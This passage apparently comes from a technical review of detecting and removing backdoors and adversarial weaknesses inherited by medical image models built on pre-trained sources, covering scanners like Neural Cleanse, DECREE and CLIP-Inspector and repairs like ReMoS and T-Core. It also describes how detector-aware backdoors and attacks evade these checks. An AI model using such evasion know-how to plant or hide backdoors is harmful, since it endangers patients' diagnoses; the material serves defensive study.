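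Simpler measures also reduce model performance. *De-identification is not enough* reports that shortening the training notes from 4,000 to 1,500 tokens lowered the attack's AUC only from 0.79 to 0.76, while the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Physics World (2026) reports that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

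## How inherited weaknesses are detected

A hospital can look for inherited weaknesses in the source model it downloads, the adapted model it builds, or each image that reaches the finished system. Scanning a model can find a backdoor before an attacker uses it, whereas checking inputs can catch an attack only while it is happening. The knowledge-graph screen described earlier works even later, because it checks a language model's answers.

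### Why clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor

A backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, as in the heart-recording example, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. Adding more ordinary images makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but still does not test how the model responds to the trigger.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in four image classifiers. In all four, more than 97% of the images containing the trigger received the attacker's label. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points lower than that of matching clean models. A hospital would struggle to notice even the largest of these losses, because if it tested a model with a true accuracy of 95% on 200 images, chance alone could move the result by about three points in either direction.

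An accuracy test is still worth doing because it can expose general faults, such as the mismatched classes that poisoned data caused in domain adaptation.

### Checking the adapted model

Neural Cleanse introduced trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to a possible trigger. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's label, so a small change to any image is enough to make the model assign that label, while a label without a backdoor normally requires a larger change.

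The method describes a possible trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. For each pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The pixel stays as it was if m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour if m is 1. The scan has three steps:

1. Choose a label y and search for the smallest trigger that makes the model give almost every clean image that label. The search minimises ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|, where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x′) is from y, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts.
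2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Compare the sizes of the triggers, and flag any label whose trigger is much smaller than the rest.

The comparison uses an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their median. An index above 2 marks an outlier, and only unusually small triggers count.

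Suppose a skin classifier has seven diagnoses, and the smallest triggers for six of them cover 90, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The trigger for "harmless mole" covers only 20. The median is 98 and the MAD is 7, so the index for "harmless mole" is 78 / 10.4, or about 7.5. None of the others exceeds 1.2. The scan would flag the model and identify the label that the attacker probably chose.

Wang and colleagues scanned the four backdoored classifiers, two more that other researchers had backdoored, and the clean versions. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The scan also wrongly flagged labels in two of the backdoored models, including 23 in a face-recognition system with 1,283 people. The models recognised digits, traffic signs and faces, so the test included no medical data. One classifier had been built by transfer learning, but its backdoor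 was not inherited because it came from poisoned fine-tuning data.

Many medical classifiers have too few labels for this comparison. If a model sorts X-rays into pneumonia and normal, the median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both are equally far from it. The index is then 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, for both labels, however large the triggers are. A two-class model therefore always passes, even with an obvious backdoor. The number of labels also seemed to affect how large a trigger the scan could find. The scan detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face-recognition system, but only up to 18% in a digit classifier with ten labels.

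Other backdoors escape detection for different reasons. If the attacker targets many labels at once, small triggers are no longer unusual. On a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, detection became very difficult once more than eight had backdoors. A trigger that works only on images from certain classes requires a separate search for each pair of labels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier scanners miss triggers that are not fixed pixels, such as a change in an image's style. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) note that these scanners also fail when a backdoor targets a few specific images and has no trigger to reconstruct. The patient-specific attack on the skin-cancer system was of this kind.

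A scan can also flag a model that nobody has tampered with. It searches for one pattern that pushes many images to the same label, and some untampered models have this weakness. For example, universal perturbations made X-ray networks label most images as normal. The cause may not matter much to a hospital deciding whether to use the model, since the weakness is real either way, but it does matter to anyone accusing a supplier of planting a backdoor.

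#### CLIP-Inspector and prompt-tuned models

Neural Cleanse favours triggers that change few pixels, so it is poorly suited to detecting faint triggers spread over a whole image. CLIP-Inspector, the detector by Jindal and colleagues, looks for these faint triggers in models adapted by prompt learning. They studied a form of prompt learning in which a small extra network produces a different prompt for each image. The trigger barely changes the image's features but strongly changes the prompt, which leads to the wrong answer.

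For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern that changes every pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. The pattern must raise the score of that class above its closest competitor on about 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes. The detector then records two things: how often the pattern works on other images, and how low the search drove its loss. A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low loss, so the score for class c is

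S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c),

where each z is the number of standard deviations from the average over all classes. The scores are standardised once more, and a class at least two standard deviations above the average marks the model as backdoored.

The test covered ten public image collections, including pets, food, aircraft, textures and satellite pictures, but nothing medical. For each collection, the experimenters trained one clean model and four with different backdoors. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, an accuracy of 94%, which the paper's conclusion misreports as the share of poisoned models detected. The detector caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models (95%) and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

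CLIP-Inspector separated backdoored from clean models with an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same task, scored 0.495, no better than guessing, and a newer scanner of the same type scored 0.687. CLIP-Inspector was also faster, scanning 50 classes in under an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

All three errors occurred on the aircraft, texture and satellite image datasets, where the models were least accurate on unfamiliar classes. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the signal shrinks when classes are hard to tell apart. They argue that nobody would bother to backdoor such a poor model, but this is less reassuring in medicine, where neighbouring diagnoses often look alike and several of the chest X-ray and tissue models in the prompt experiments described earlier had low accuracy.

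Like Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector has difficulty with small numbers of classes. No value in a set of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the set's average, so a model with four or fewer classes can never reach the threshold of 2. With two classes, the higher standardised score is identical for every model, so a different threshold would not help. A hospital would have to look at the raw success rates instead. On four of the collections, reconstructed patterns worked on 91.1% of images for backdoored classes and 4.6% for the others.

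Jindal and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the detector and made the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. They report that detection remained reliable, and the precaution reduced the attack success rate from about 98% to 64%.

#### Looking for poisoned examples in borrowed data

A hospital can also use an adapted model to search its training set for poisoned examples. Many methods assume that the model's features separate these examples from clean ones. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption often fails when the developer trains only the head. The frozen encoder has not learned to single out the trigger, so poisoned images have features similar to those of clean images.

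In one experiment, researchers poisoned a set of small photographs so that 20% of the target class carried a trigger, then tried six detection methods. When the trigger was a visible patch, the best method found 72% of the poisoned images. The same method found none when the trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image. The method that did best on the blended trigger found 64%, but it also discarded 37% of the clean images, which a hospital with little data could hardly spare. After the researchers removed the images each method flagged and retrained the model, the attack still succeeded between 39% and 92% of the time.

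### Checking the source model

An encoder has no class labels, so a backdoor scan cannot search for a trigger one label at a time. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector called DECREE, which instead checks how similar the features of different images become when the images carry the same candidate trigger.

A typical backdoor in an encoder gives every triggered image nearly the same features as the attacker's target. Feng and colleagues measured this effect with 1,024 photographs. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the photographs' features from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

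Because the trigger is unknown, DECREE starts with a random mask and pattern and applies them to a batch of varied images. It then adjusts both to find the smallest mask for which the average similarity between the altered images exceeds 0.99. The final measure is roughly the share of the image that the mask covers, and DECREE flags the encoder if this is below 0.1. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, DECREE would flag an encoder if the reconstructed trigger covered 1,500 pixels (3%), but not if it covered 12,000 (24%).

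In a test on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones, DECREE missed three of the backdoored encoders and flagged two of the clean ones, giving a sensitivity of 99.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. Each scan took 15 to 20 seconds in a timing test on ten small encoders. DECREE also worked when the images used for the scan came from a different collection than the encoder's training data, which matters to hospitals because they rarely have access to that data.

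But the backdoors in this test were easy to detect. Feng and colleagues included only encoders whose backdoors worked very well, and most of the triggers were compact patches. They acknowledge that DECREE may miss triggers spread across the image and some stealthier attacks, and that it can't handle text triggers. An attacker who knew the method produced a backdoored encoder that it missed, although the attack success rate on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

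All the encoders were convolutional networks, whereas many pathology encoders are vision transformers. None of the test data were medical. Chest X-rays resemble one another far more than everyday photographs do, so their features may be similar before anyone adds a trigger. A small mask might then push similarity above 0.99 even in a clean encoder. A hospital should probably scan with varied images and run the same scan on an encoder it trusts.

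#### Why a pass before adaptation does not certify the adapted model

A scan of the source model, s, can miss weaknesses in the adapted model, A(s, D), on which patients depend. Adaptation can complete a latent backdoor or activate a dormant one, and poisoned clinical data or a malicious prompt can add a new one. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose scanners missed a backdoor that was inactive before fine-tuning, but a specialised detector found it in CLIP models.

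When one adapted model passes a security test, that does not show that another model built on the same source is safe. Feng and colleagues adapted one backdoored encoder to three tasks and ran Neural Cleanse on each classifier.

| New task | Anomaly index | Result at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, including the attacker's target | 2.18 | Flagged |
| Everyday objects | 1.23 | Passed |
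| Traffic signs | 1.49 | Passed |

The two passes may have been correct, because neither task contained the attacker's target class and the backdoor may have been useless there. But a hospital that scanned only the traffic-sign model would have had no warning about the encoder. Similarly, in a hospital group, one department's clean scan of a skin classifier would be weak evidence that another department could safely use the same encoder.

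### Checking each incoming input

An input detector runs while the system is in use and can hold back a suspicious image for a person to read, but the model may still have a backdoor.

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) looks for a mismatch between an image and its features. If a trigger makes an encoder give a picture of a cat the features of an aeroplane, a picture rebuilt from those features should not look like the cat. The defender trains a decoder to rebuild images from their features, with a few small patches of the original as a guide. To check a new image, DeDe rebuilds it using even less of the original and flags it if the error is large. Training the decoder requires neither labels nor knowledge of the trigger.

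The experimenters tested DeDe on five attacks against encoders trained on everyday photographs. Half of the test inputs contained triggers. The last column gives the AUC when the decoder was trained on a different set of photographs.

| Attack | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | AUC | AUC, different photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.912 | 0.911 |
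| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.925 | 0.798 |

DeDe did well on DRUPE, a stealthy attack that evaded DECREE. It was weaker on CTRL and BadCLIP, both of which use invisible triggers. A different, prompt-based attack is also called BadCLIP.

The first two columns add up to about 100% in every row, as would happen if half of the inputs carried triggers and the threshold flagged exactly half of all inputs. A hospital would not know how many of its images carried triggers, so it could not set a threshold this way. Hou and colleagues also propose a fixed threshold of 1.5 times the average error in training, but the reported rates do not appear to come from it. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is safer to rely on than the first two columns.

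At a false alarm rate of 6.9%, a department that processed 500 images a day would set aside about 35 of them even without any attacks. Input checks can also be slow, and Zhang and colleagues note that some require up to 100 times as much processing.

Hou and colleagues used no medical images, and the method may work less well on such images. A cat and an aeroplane look very different, but an X-ray with early pneumonia looks much like a normal one. If a trigger moved the features only from "pneumonia" to "normal", the rebuilt image might differ too little from the original to be flagged.

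A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can build a more specific filter. Neural Cleanse finds the network units that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and flags any input that activates them. When the filter flagged 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four models whose backdoors came from poisoned training data. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the other two models, probably because their reconstructed triggers differed more from the real ones.

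#### Adversarial examples

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) describes the detection of adversarial inputs as a yes-or-no classification of images as legitimate or altered. This appeared easy in early medical studies. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Simple detectors that used the classifier's internal features had an AUC above 98% against all four attack methods.

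One of these detectors relies on how an image's features are placed among those of other images. It finds the n nearest neighbours, measures their distances r₁ to rₙ, and computes the local intrinsic dimensionality:

LID = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / rₙ)].

For example, a normal image with neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 would have a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4. An image that lies away from the others might have neighbours at nearly equal distances, such as 3.5, 3.8 and 4, which would give an LID of 16.2. A high value suggests that the image's features lie in a region that normal images rarely occupy.

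Ma and colleagues think that adversarial medical images were easy to detect because the attacks altered wide areas outside the lesion. A classifier normally takes its evidence from a small region, so these changes gave the altered images unusual features. The researchers also found that medical networks failed under smaller perturbations than networks for everyday photographs did. The two findings are compatible, since a small perturbation can still change the features a lot.

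The attackers in this test had full knowledge of the classifier but were not trying to avoid the detectors. The detectors had also learned from adversarial examples made for that purpose. A real attacker could look for a perturbation that changes the diagnosis while keeping the features close to normal. In their review, *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) describe a later attack of this kind, called the hierarchical feature constraint. They report that it effectively evaded detection on X-rays and retinal photographs with two types of network, but they give no detection rates.

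The AUC of 98% therefore applies only to attackers who ignore the detector. Reusing a public encoder may make evasion easier, because an attacker can study many of the features the detector relies on. Ashraf and colleagues also describe a detector for chest X-rays and health records that looks for anomalies in explanations of the model's answers. It reportedly works across different attacks without retraining, which is useful against unfamiliar attacks, but this does not show whether it works against an attacker who has prepared for it.

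### How many flagged models are compromised

Model scanners have the same problem as the knowledge-graph screen: if compromised models are rare, most flags are false alarms. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is compromised, that the scanner flags 90% of compromised models, and that it wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how common compromised medical models are. Among 100,000 models, the scan would give these results:

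| | Compromised | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, are compromised. Passing lowers the probability that a model is compromised from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500, but the final probability is low mainly because compromise was assumed to be rare.

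Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting the last few backdoors. If the scanner detected every compromised model, the share of flagged models that are actually compromised would rise only to 2.0%. If it still detected 90% but wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound models instead of 5%, that share would be 15%. With the error rates measured for DECREE, the share would be about 5%.

A second scan can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the illustrative error rates, flags from two independent scanners would raise the probability of compromise to about 24%. But Neural Cleanse and DECREE both search for small triggers, so both could easily flag a model that has only an ordinary weakness, and the real probability would be lower.

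The chance that a flagged model is compromised also depends on its source. If one in 20 anonymous uploads were compromised, almost half of the flagged uploads would be compromised. Supplier records can therefore affect how much weight a flag deserves.

A hospital's response to a flagged model should depend on the consequences of a mistake. If the hospital has just downloaded a free encoder, it can choose another without proving that anything is wrong with the first. Withdrawing a system that clinicians already use could delay diagnoses, so a single flag would justify further tests and closer human review before withdrawal.

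### A test sequence for a hospital with little clean data

Tests that need no clean labelled images are a sensible first step. In the table, "rule out" means "make unlikely", and the error rates for the backdoor scans come from non-medical images.

| Order | Test | Data needed | What a pass can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan the source encoder with DECREE | Varied public images, no labels | A compact trigger that gives all images nearly the same features | Faint or text triggers, and backdoors that become active after adaptation |
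| 2 | Adapt the model and measure accuracy for each class | A few dozen labelled clinical images kept out of training | Large general faults, such as two diagnoses swapped | Every well-made backdoor |
| 3 | Scan the adapted model with Neural Cleanse, or with CLIP-Inspector if it is based on CLIP | Clean clinical images for Neural Cleanse, about 1,000 unrelated unlabelled images for CLIP-Inspector | A single label that one small or faint trigger can reach unusually easily | Backdoors in models with very few classes, style triggers, and attacks on individual images |
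| 4 | Adapt a second source model with the same data and repeat the scan | No further clinical data | A strong weakness that comes only from the first source model | Weaknesses that both sources share, and poison in the clinical data |
| 5 | Add tags, markers and other common marks to clean images | The images from test 2 | Strong reliance on those marks | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
| 6 | Screen inputs once the system is in use | Unlabelled images to train the detector | Nothing about the model, although it may catch some attacks | Attackers who have prepared for the detector |

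The second test gives the hospital only limited evidence. If the model correctly classifies all 20 images from one class, its true error rate for that class could still be as high as 14%. This result would rule out a complete mix-up of two diagnoses, but not a moderate loss of accuracy.

The fourth test takes more work than the others, but it is the only one that directly checks whether a weakness is inherited. It is especially useful for two-class models, for which the standard thresholds fail. The hospital can compare the sizes or success rates of the triggers reconstructed from the two models, instead of comparing labels within one model. If changing 20 pixels produces the label "normal" in the first model but the second requires 400, the first source model is suspect even if neither classifier exceeds a threshold. The second source model should come from a different developer and, if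 possible, be pre-trained on different data.

These scanners are of little use for language models or speech recognition, where triggers are words or voices. If a prompt is suspect, the hospital can train a replacement without first determining whether the original is compromised, as DePLe does. For any model, a pass applies only to the version tested, so the hospital should repeat the tests on the adapted model after every round of retraining and every change of prompt or adapter.

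## How inherited weaknesses are removed or reduced

A hospital that distrusts its source model can keep only part of that model, train it further to remove the weakness, or start from a different one. These methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and hospitals with few images tend to lose the most. The choice also depends on the weakness, since a method that makes adversarial examples less effective may leave a backdoor in place.

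### Changing the starting point

Training from random weights avoids every weakness in the source model's weights, including undiscovered ones. It doesn't remove weaknesses that any network would learn from the clinical data. It also loses the benefit of pre-training. In Bortsova and colleagues' small retinal experiment, AUC was 27 points lower without it.

A smaller network may lose less when it is trained from scratch, as Raghu and colleagues' test on 5,000 retinal photographs suggests. In *Deepening into the suitability of using pre-trained models of ImageNet*, Alzubaidi, Duan and colleagues (2021) designed a small network for tasks with few classes, trained it from scratch, and compared it with fine-tuned ImageNet versions of ResNet50 and Xception. They used 3,087 images of feet with and without diabetic ulcers, 1,352 images of blood cells, and 20,040 images of skin lesions. They report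 that the small network was competitive with the larger ones, whether the training set was small or large.

The skin result needs caution because a network could have scored well partly by recognising where an image came from. The 10,000 harmless lesions came from one collection, which supplied only 584 of the malignant ones, and the rest came from older collections or were altered copies. The study also measured accuracy, not security. The security gain comes from having weights that an attacker can't download, and small networks aren't necessarily harder to attack. In the CIFAR-10 research described earlier, smaller pre-trained networks lost more of their accuracy under attack than larger ones.

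Pre-training on medical images usually preserves more accuracy than starting from random weights, and it may reduce reliance on some shortcuts, as RadImageNet did. It also protects against attackers whose surrogate models started from ImageNet, but not against those who download the medical model and use that instead. The pathology encoders that all failed on the same perturbation did so even though they were pre-trained on tissue slides.

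A hospital group could pre-train its own source model and keep the weights private. Outsiders could then neither study the model nor supply a tampered copy. But this requires a large collection of images, and the model may memorise patients' records. The weights also stay private only while every system built on them does. If one hospital trains only a new head on the group's encoder and publishes the resulting classifier, the encoder becomes public too.

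#### What secrecy can do

Keeping the architecture and source model secret makes it harder for an attacker to build a good surrogate. But in Bortsova and colleagues' main retinal test, attacks built on a pre-trained surrogate with a different architecture still lowered a pre-trained network's AUC far below the level of random guessing. An attacker could also prepare one perturbation for each popular source model and try them all.

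Keeping a model's design secret doesn't change the model, so every weakness is still there if the design leaks. Secrecy also gives no protection against someone who planted a backdoor in the source model, because that person already knows what input triggers it.

### Copying the features but not the weights

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tried to combine the security of a random start with the accuracy of pre-training. They start a new network from random weights and train it to imitate the source model's features on the new task's images. The training loss is

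L_ce + λ Σ ‖g_l(x) − g₀,l(x)‖²,

where L_ce is the usual classification error, g_l(x) is the output of layer l in the new network, g₀,l(x) is the output of the same layer in the source model, and λ sets how much imitation counts.

The new network has to match the source model only on the training images and can differ from it on others, so a perturbation that turns an image into an unusual input for the source model may have little effect on the new network. Chin and colleagues loosen the match further by randomly dropping some features during training (dropout) and averaging the weights from many points in the training run.

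The tests used photographs of dogs, birds, flowers, indoor scenes and human activities. The attacker had the public ImageNet network but not the adapted one. The attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before perturbation that the model got wrong afterward. The table gives averages over the five tasks for ResNet-18. DELTA is a form of fine-tuning that also imitates the source model's features but starts from its weights.

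| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, a third of the data | Attack success rate, a third of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELTA | 83.0% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 79.2% |
| Random start | 67.9% | 5.5% | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% | 72.7% | 9.3% |

Renofeation was almost as resistant to attack as a network trained from scratch, and was only 1.3 points less accurate than DELTA. With between about 7 and 33 training images per class, it lost 2.7 points, while training from scratch lost 36. The random start and the looser match both improved security. When the network used imitation from a random start without dropout or averaging, attacks succeeded 32% of the time.

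Accuracy dropped most on dogs, from 84.4% to 78.1%. Chin and colleagues think this is because the dog photographs are part of ImageNet, so the source weights already held nearly everything the task needed. A hospital might see a similar loss if it replaced the weights of a foundation model trained on the same type of scan.

A person would probably notice the perturbations, because they could change each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, compared with 1% in Bortsova and colleagues' main tests. The comparison also does not cover an attacker who obtains the adapted model's weights.

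### Keeping only the weights the task needs

A hospital that needs a model to distinguish two diagnoses may start from a source model that recognises a thousand kinds of object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *ReMoS* that the weights not needed for the new task are a liability, because fine-tuning on a small dataset hardly changes them and any faults they contain survive. They measured how often inputs that fooled the source model also fooled models fine-tuned from it. Across seven kinds of adversarial example and backdoor, the rate ranged from 53% to 98%, and it exceeded 94% for three of the four kinds that affect language models.

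ReMoS has four steps:

1. Run the new task's examples through the source model and record how often they activate each part of it.
2. Score each weight by combining this record with the weight's size.
3. Keep the weights that seem relevant and reset the others.
4. Fine-tune the whole model on the new task.

The silent unit from the earlier backdoor example shows why this could work. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves that unit's weight at −3, so the trigger still makes the model miss fluid around the lung. If ReMoS resets the weight to 0.05, the trigger changes the score from 2 to 2.1 instead of to −4, and the model still reports fluid with a probability of 0.89.

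In image models, ReMoS reduced inherited adversarial weaknesses by 63–78% and inherited backdoors by 86%, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In language models, it reduced adversarial weaknesses by 40% and backdoors by 50–61%, while accuracy fell by less than 3%.

A later comparison was less favourable. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, point out that ReMoS removed only 10% of the weights in ResNet18 and 3% in ResNet50. Their own method, SEAM, searches directly for a small set of weights that can do the new task. It gives each weight a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and minimises

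classification error + α × (share of weights kept).

SEAM removed about half the weights before fine-tuning. The table shows averages over five tasks. The inheritance rate is the share of adversarial examples that the adapted model misclassified.

| Method | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 inheritance rate | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 inheritance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% |
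| ReMoS | 74% | 40% | 82% | 19% |
| SEAM | 79% | 19% | 84% | 14% |

In the original ReMoS experiments, the average inheritance rate for ResNet18 was 15%, whereas Qi and colleagues measured 40%. They attribute the difference to dropout, which the original experiments used during fine-tuning and theirs did not. When they added it, the rates fell to 44% for ordinary fine-tuning, 20% for ReMoS and 12% for SEAM. Dropout alone reduced inheritance on ResNet18 almost as much as ReMoS did without dropout. It is a standard training option, so a hospital could try it before anything more elaborate.

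These results are now mainly of historical interest. The image tests used convolutional networks and everyday photographs, while many current medical foundation models are vision transformers. Renofeation would also take a lot of compute for a large foundation model, because it trains a full-sized network from random weights.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training doesn't try to separate useful weights from harmful ones. It changes what the model learns by solving

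min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part finds the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that maximizes the model's error L on image x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average, E, of that worst-case error.

A model with two features shows how this affects accuracy. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive score means disease. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can lower a sick patient's score by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Suppose the patient's features are (1, 0.3) and ε is 0.5.

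| Weights | Score, no attack | Error, no attack | Score, worst case | Error, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 3.8 | 0.02 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training selects the first set of weights because its error is lower without an attack. Adversarial training selects the second, which does not rely on a useful but fragile feature and still detects the disease under attack. Across many patients, losing such features can reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

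A developer can use this objective during pre-training, fine-tuning or both. In robust pre-training, the supplier does most of the work. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, adversarial fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy much less when the source model was robust. A hospital planning adversarial fine-tuning therefore has good reason to look for a robust source model first.

Some medical evidence supports adversarial fine-tuning. It made SafeMed-R1, the vision-language system discussed earlier, far more resistant to attack than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the test was large and covered eight kinds of image, so a hospital fine-tuning a model on a few hundred scans can't use the result to predict how much accuracy it would lose on unaltered images.

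Adversarial training may also help less against attacks prepared on the source model. When Chin and colleagues added it to DELTA, average accuracy fell by 1.3 points and the attack success rate fell by 20 points, to 55%. Adding dropout and weight averaging reduced the attack success rate to 33%, well above Renofeation's 7%. Their version of adversarial training needed roughly eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training because it took three steps to build each adversarial example and ran for twice as long.

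### Making scans look more like photographs

Chen and Luo (2024), in *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, argue that fine-tuned medical networks are fragile partly because grey scans look so unlike the colour photographs in ImageNet. They therefore place two small trainable modules in front of the pre-trained network. The first processes the scan's texture, and the second turns the result into a colour image.

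Colouring could erase a faint lesion, so the training loss also penalises changes in texture:

α × classification error + (1 − α) × texture change.

To measure texture, Chen and Luo count how often pixels of one brightness lie at a set distance and direction from pixels of another. Counting dark and light pixels alone would not distinguish the rows 0 0 1 1 and 0 1 0 1, which have two of each. But one of the three neighbouring pairs differs in the first row and all three differ in the second, so contrast, the average squared difference within a pair, is 1/3 for the first row and 1 for the second. Chen and Luo use contrast and four similar measures in several directions, and penalise the image in each training batch whose texture changes most.

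They tested the method on brain MRI, chest CT, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. They reduced each task to two classes, for example by combining three kinds of brain tumour, and balanced the classes by discarding images from the larger ones. The source models were ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with ImageNet weights. All four attacks used the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error. FGSM takes a single step, BIM and PGD take several smaller ones, and MIFGSM adds momentum to make the search less likely to get stuck.

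Chen and Luo report that the modules made the attacks less effective while accuracy remained competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. The tests covered a range of scans, which makes the result more relevant to hospitals than one from images of dogs and birds. However, the training objective includes no adversarial examples, so it doesn't directly train the network to resist them. An extra module can also make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network more robust. Testing the network on perturbations prepared on a separate surrogate model would help show whether this explains the result.

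Such a test also matters because domain assimilation could make the adapted network more resistant to direct attacks but easier to fool with perturbations made on the public ImageNet network. Chin and colleagues found that attacks from the source model worked better when the adapted model stayed closer to it. Domain assimilation makes scans resemble the images the source model was trained on, so the adapted network may need to change less during fine-tuning.

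### Removing a backdoor

Fine-Pruning is the best-known way to repair a model with a backdoor. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes units that rarely respond, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. This would remove the silent unit in the earlier example. Fine-Pruning fails if the attacker places the backdoor in units that clean images also use, which may be how the prepared attacker in the ECG experiment kept a success rate above 90% after pruning and fine-tuning.

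Another approach is distillation, which trains a new encoder to reproduce the suspect encoder's features on clean images. As in Renofeation, the new encoder never receives the suspect weights. If the training images never activate the backdoor, the new encoder should not learn it, but it may also miss useful features that those images don't contain.

A defender can also reconstruct a likely trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, and train the model to give the correct answer when the trigger is present. This depends on the reconstruction being close to the real trigger.

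In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well such defences work for a developer who can train only the head or a small part of the encoder. They tested cases where the encoder, the training set, or both were poisoned. They tried the detection methods described earlier and several ways to suppress or remove a backdoor.

Two of these, ABL and CBD, assume that a network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones. ABL sets aside the examples with the lowest error early in training and makes the model unlearn them. On a poisoned set of traffic signs, the 392 images it set aside were all clean. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 46.7%, and the trigger still worked on 64.9% of images. The assumption fails because a pre-trained encoder already has good features, so the head learns clean images as quickly as poisoned ones.

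CLP removes the encoder channels (groups of units that detect one pattern) that could react most strongly to a small change in their input. It needs no clean data, but accuracy fell along with attack success as it removed more channels. In a network trained from scratch on poisoned images, the most sensitive channels tended to be the ones the trigger used, but Zhang and colleagues found no such link in a poisoned encoder.

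Two other methods tried to repair the head using clean images. FT-SAM, which relies on fine-tuning, used a clean set one tenth the size of the original training data. It reduced the attack success rate of a visible patch from 95.0% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 21.9%. I-BAU, which reconstructs triggers, did no better with a clean set three tenths the size of the original data, leaving accuracy at 16.6% and attack success at 21.2%. These methods may work better when a developer can retrain the whole network.

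### Building outward from trusted examples

Zhang and colleagues concluded that it is easier to find a few examples that are almost certainly clean than to find every poisoned one. Their method, T-Core, starts from these examples and needs no separate clean dataset.

First, T-Core selects typical images from each class. An image must belong to the largest cluster of its class at every layer examined, and should keep the same neighbours from one layer to the next. T-Core keeps the best 1% of each class. This step assumes that most images in a class are clean.

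T-Core then enlarges its set of trusted images by training the head on the untrusted images with their given labels and the trusted images with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong labels make the head worse at classifying ordinary images, so many clean images end up with a high error, while poisoned images can keep a low error because the trigger still predicts their label. T-Core adds the images with the highest error, nearly all of which are clean. Earlier detectors looked for poisoned images among those with low error, but many clean images were there too.

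T-Core then examines the encoder by deliberately worsening the model, changing less than 1% of its weights, and identifying which channels best restore accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the others. Finally, it trains the head and the reset channels on the trusted images, gradually adds examples that fit the model well, and stops when it has accepted 90% of the dataset.

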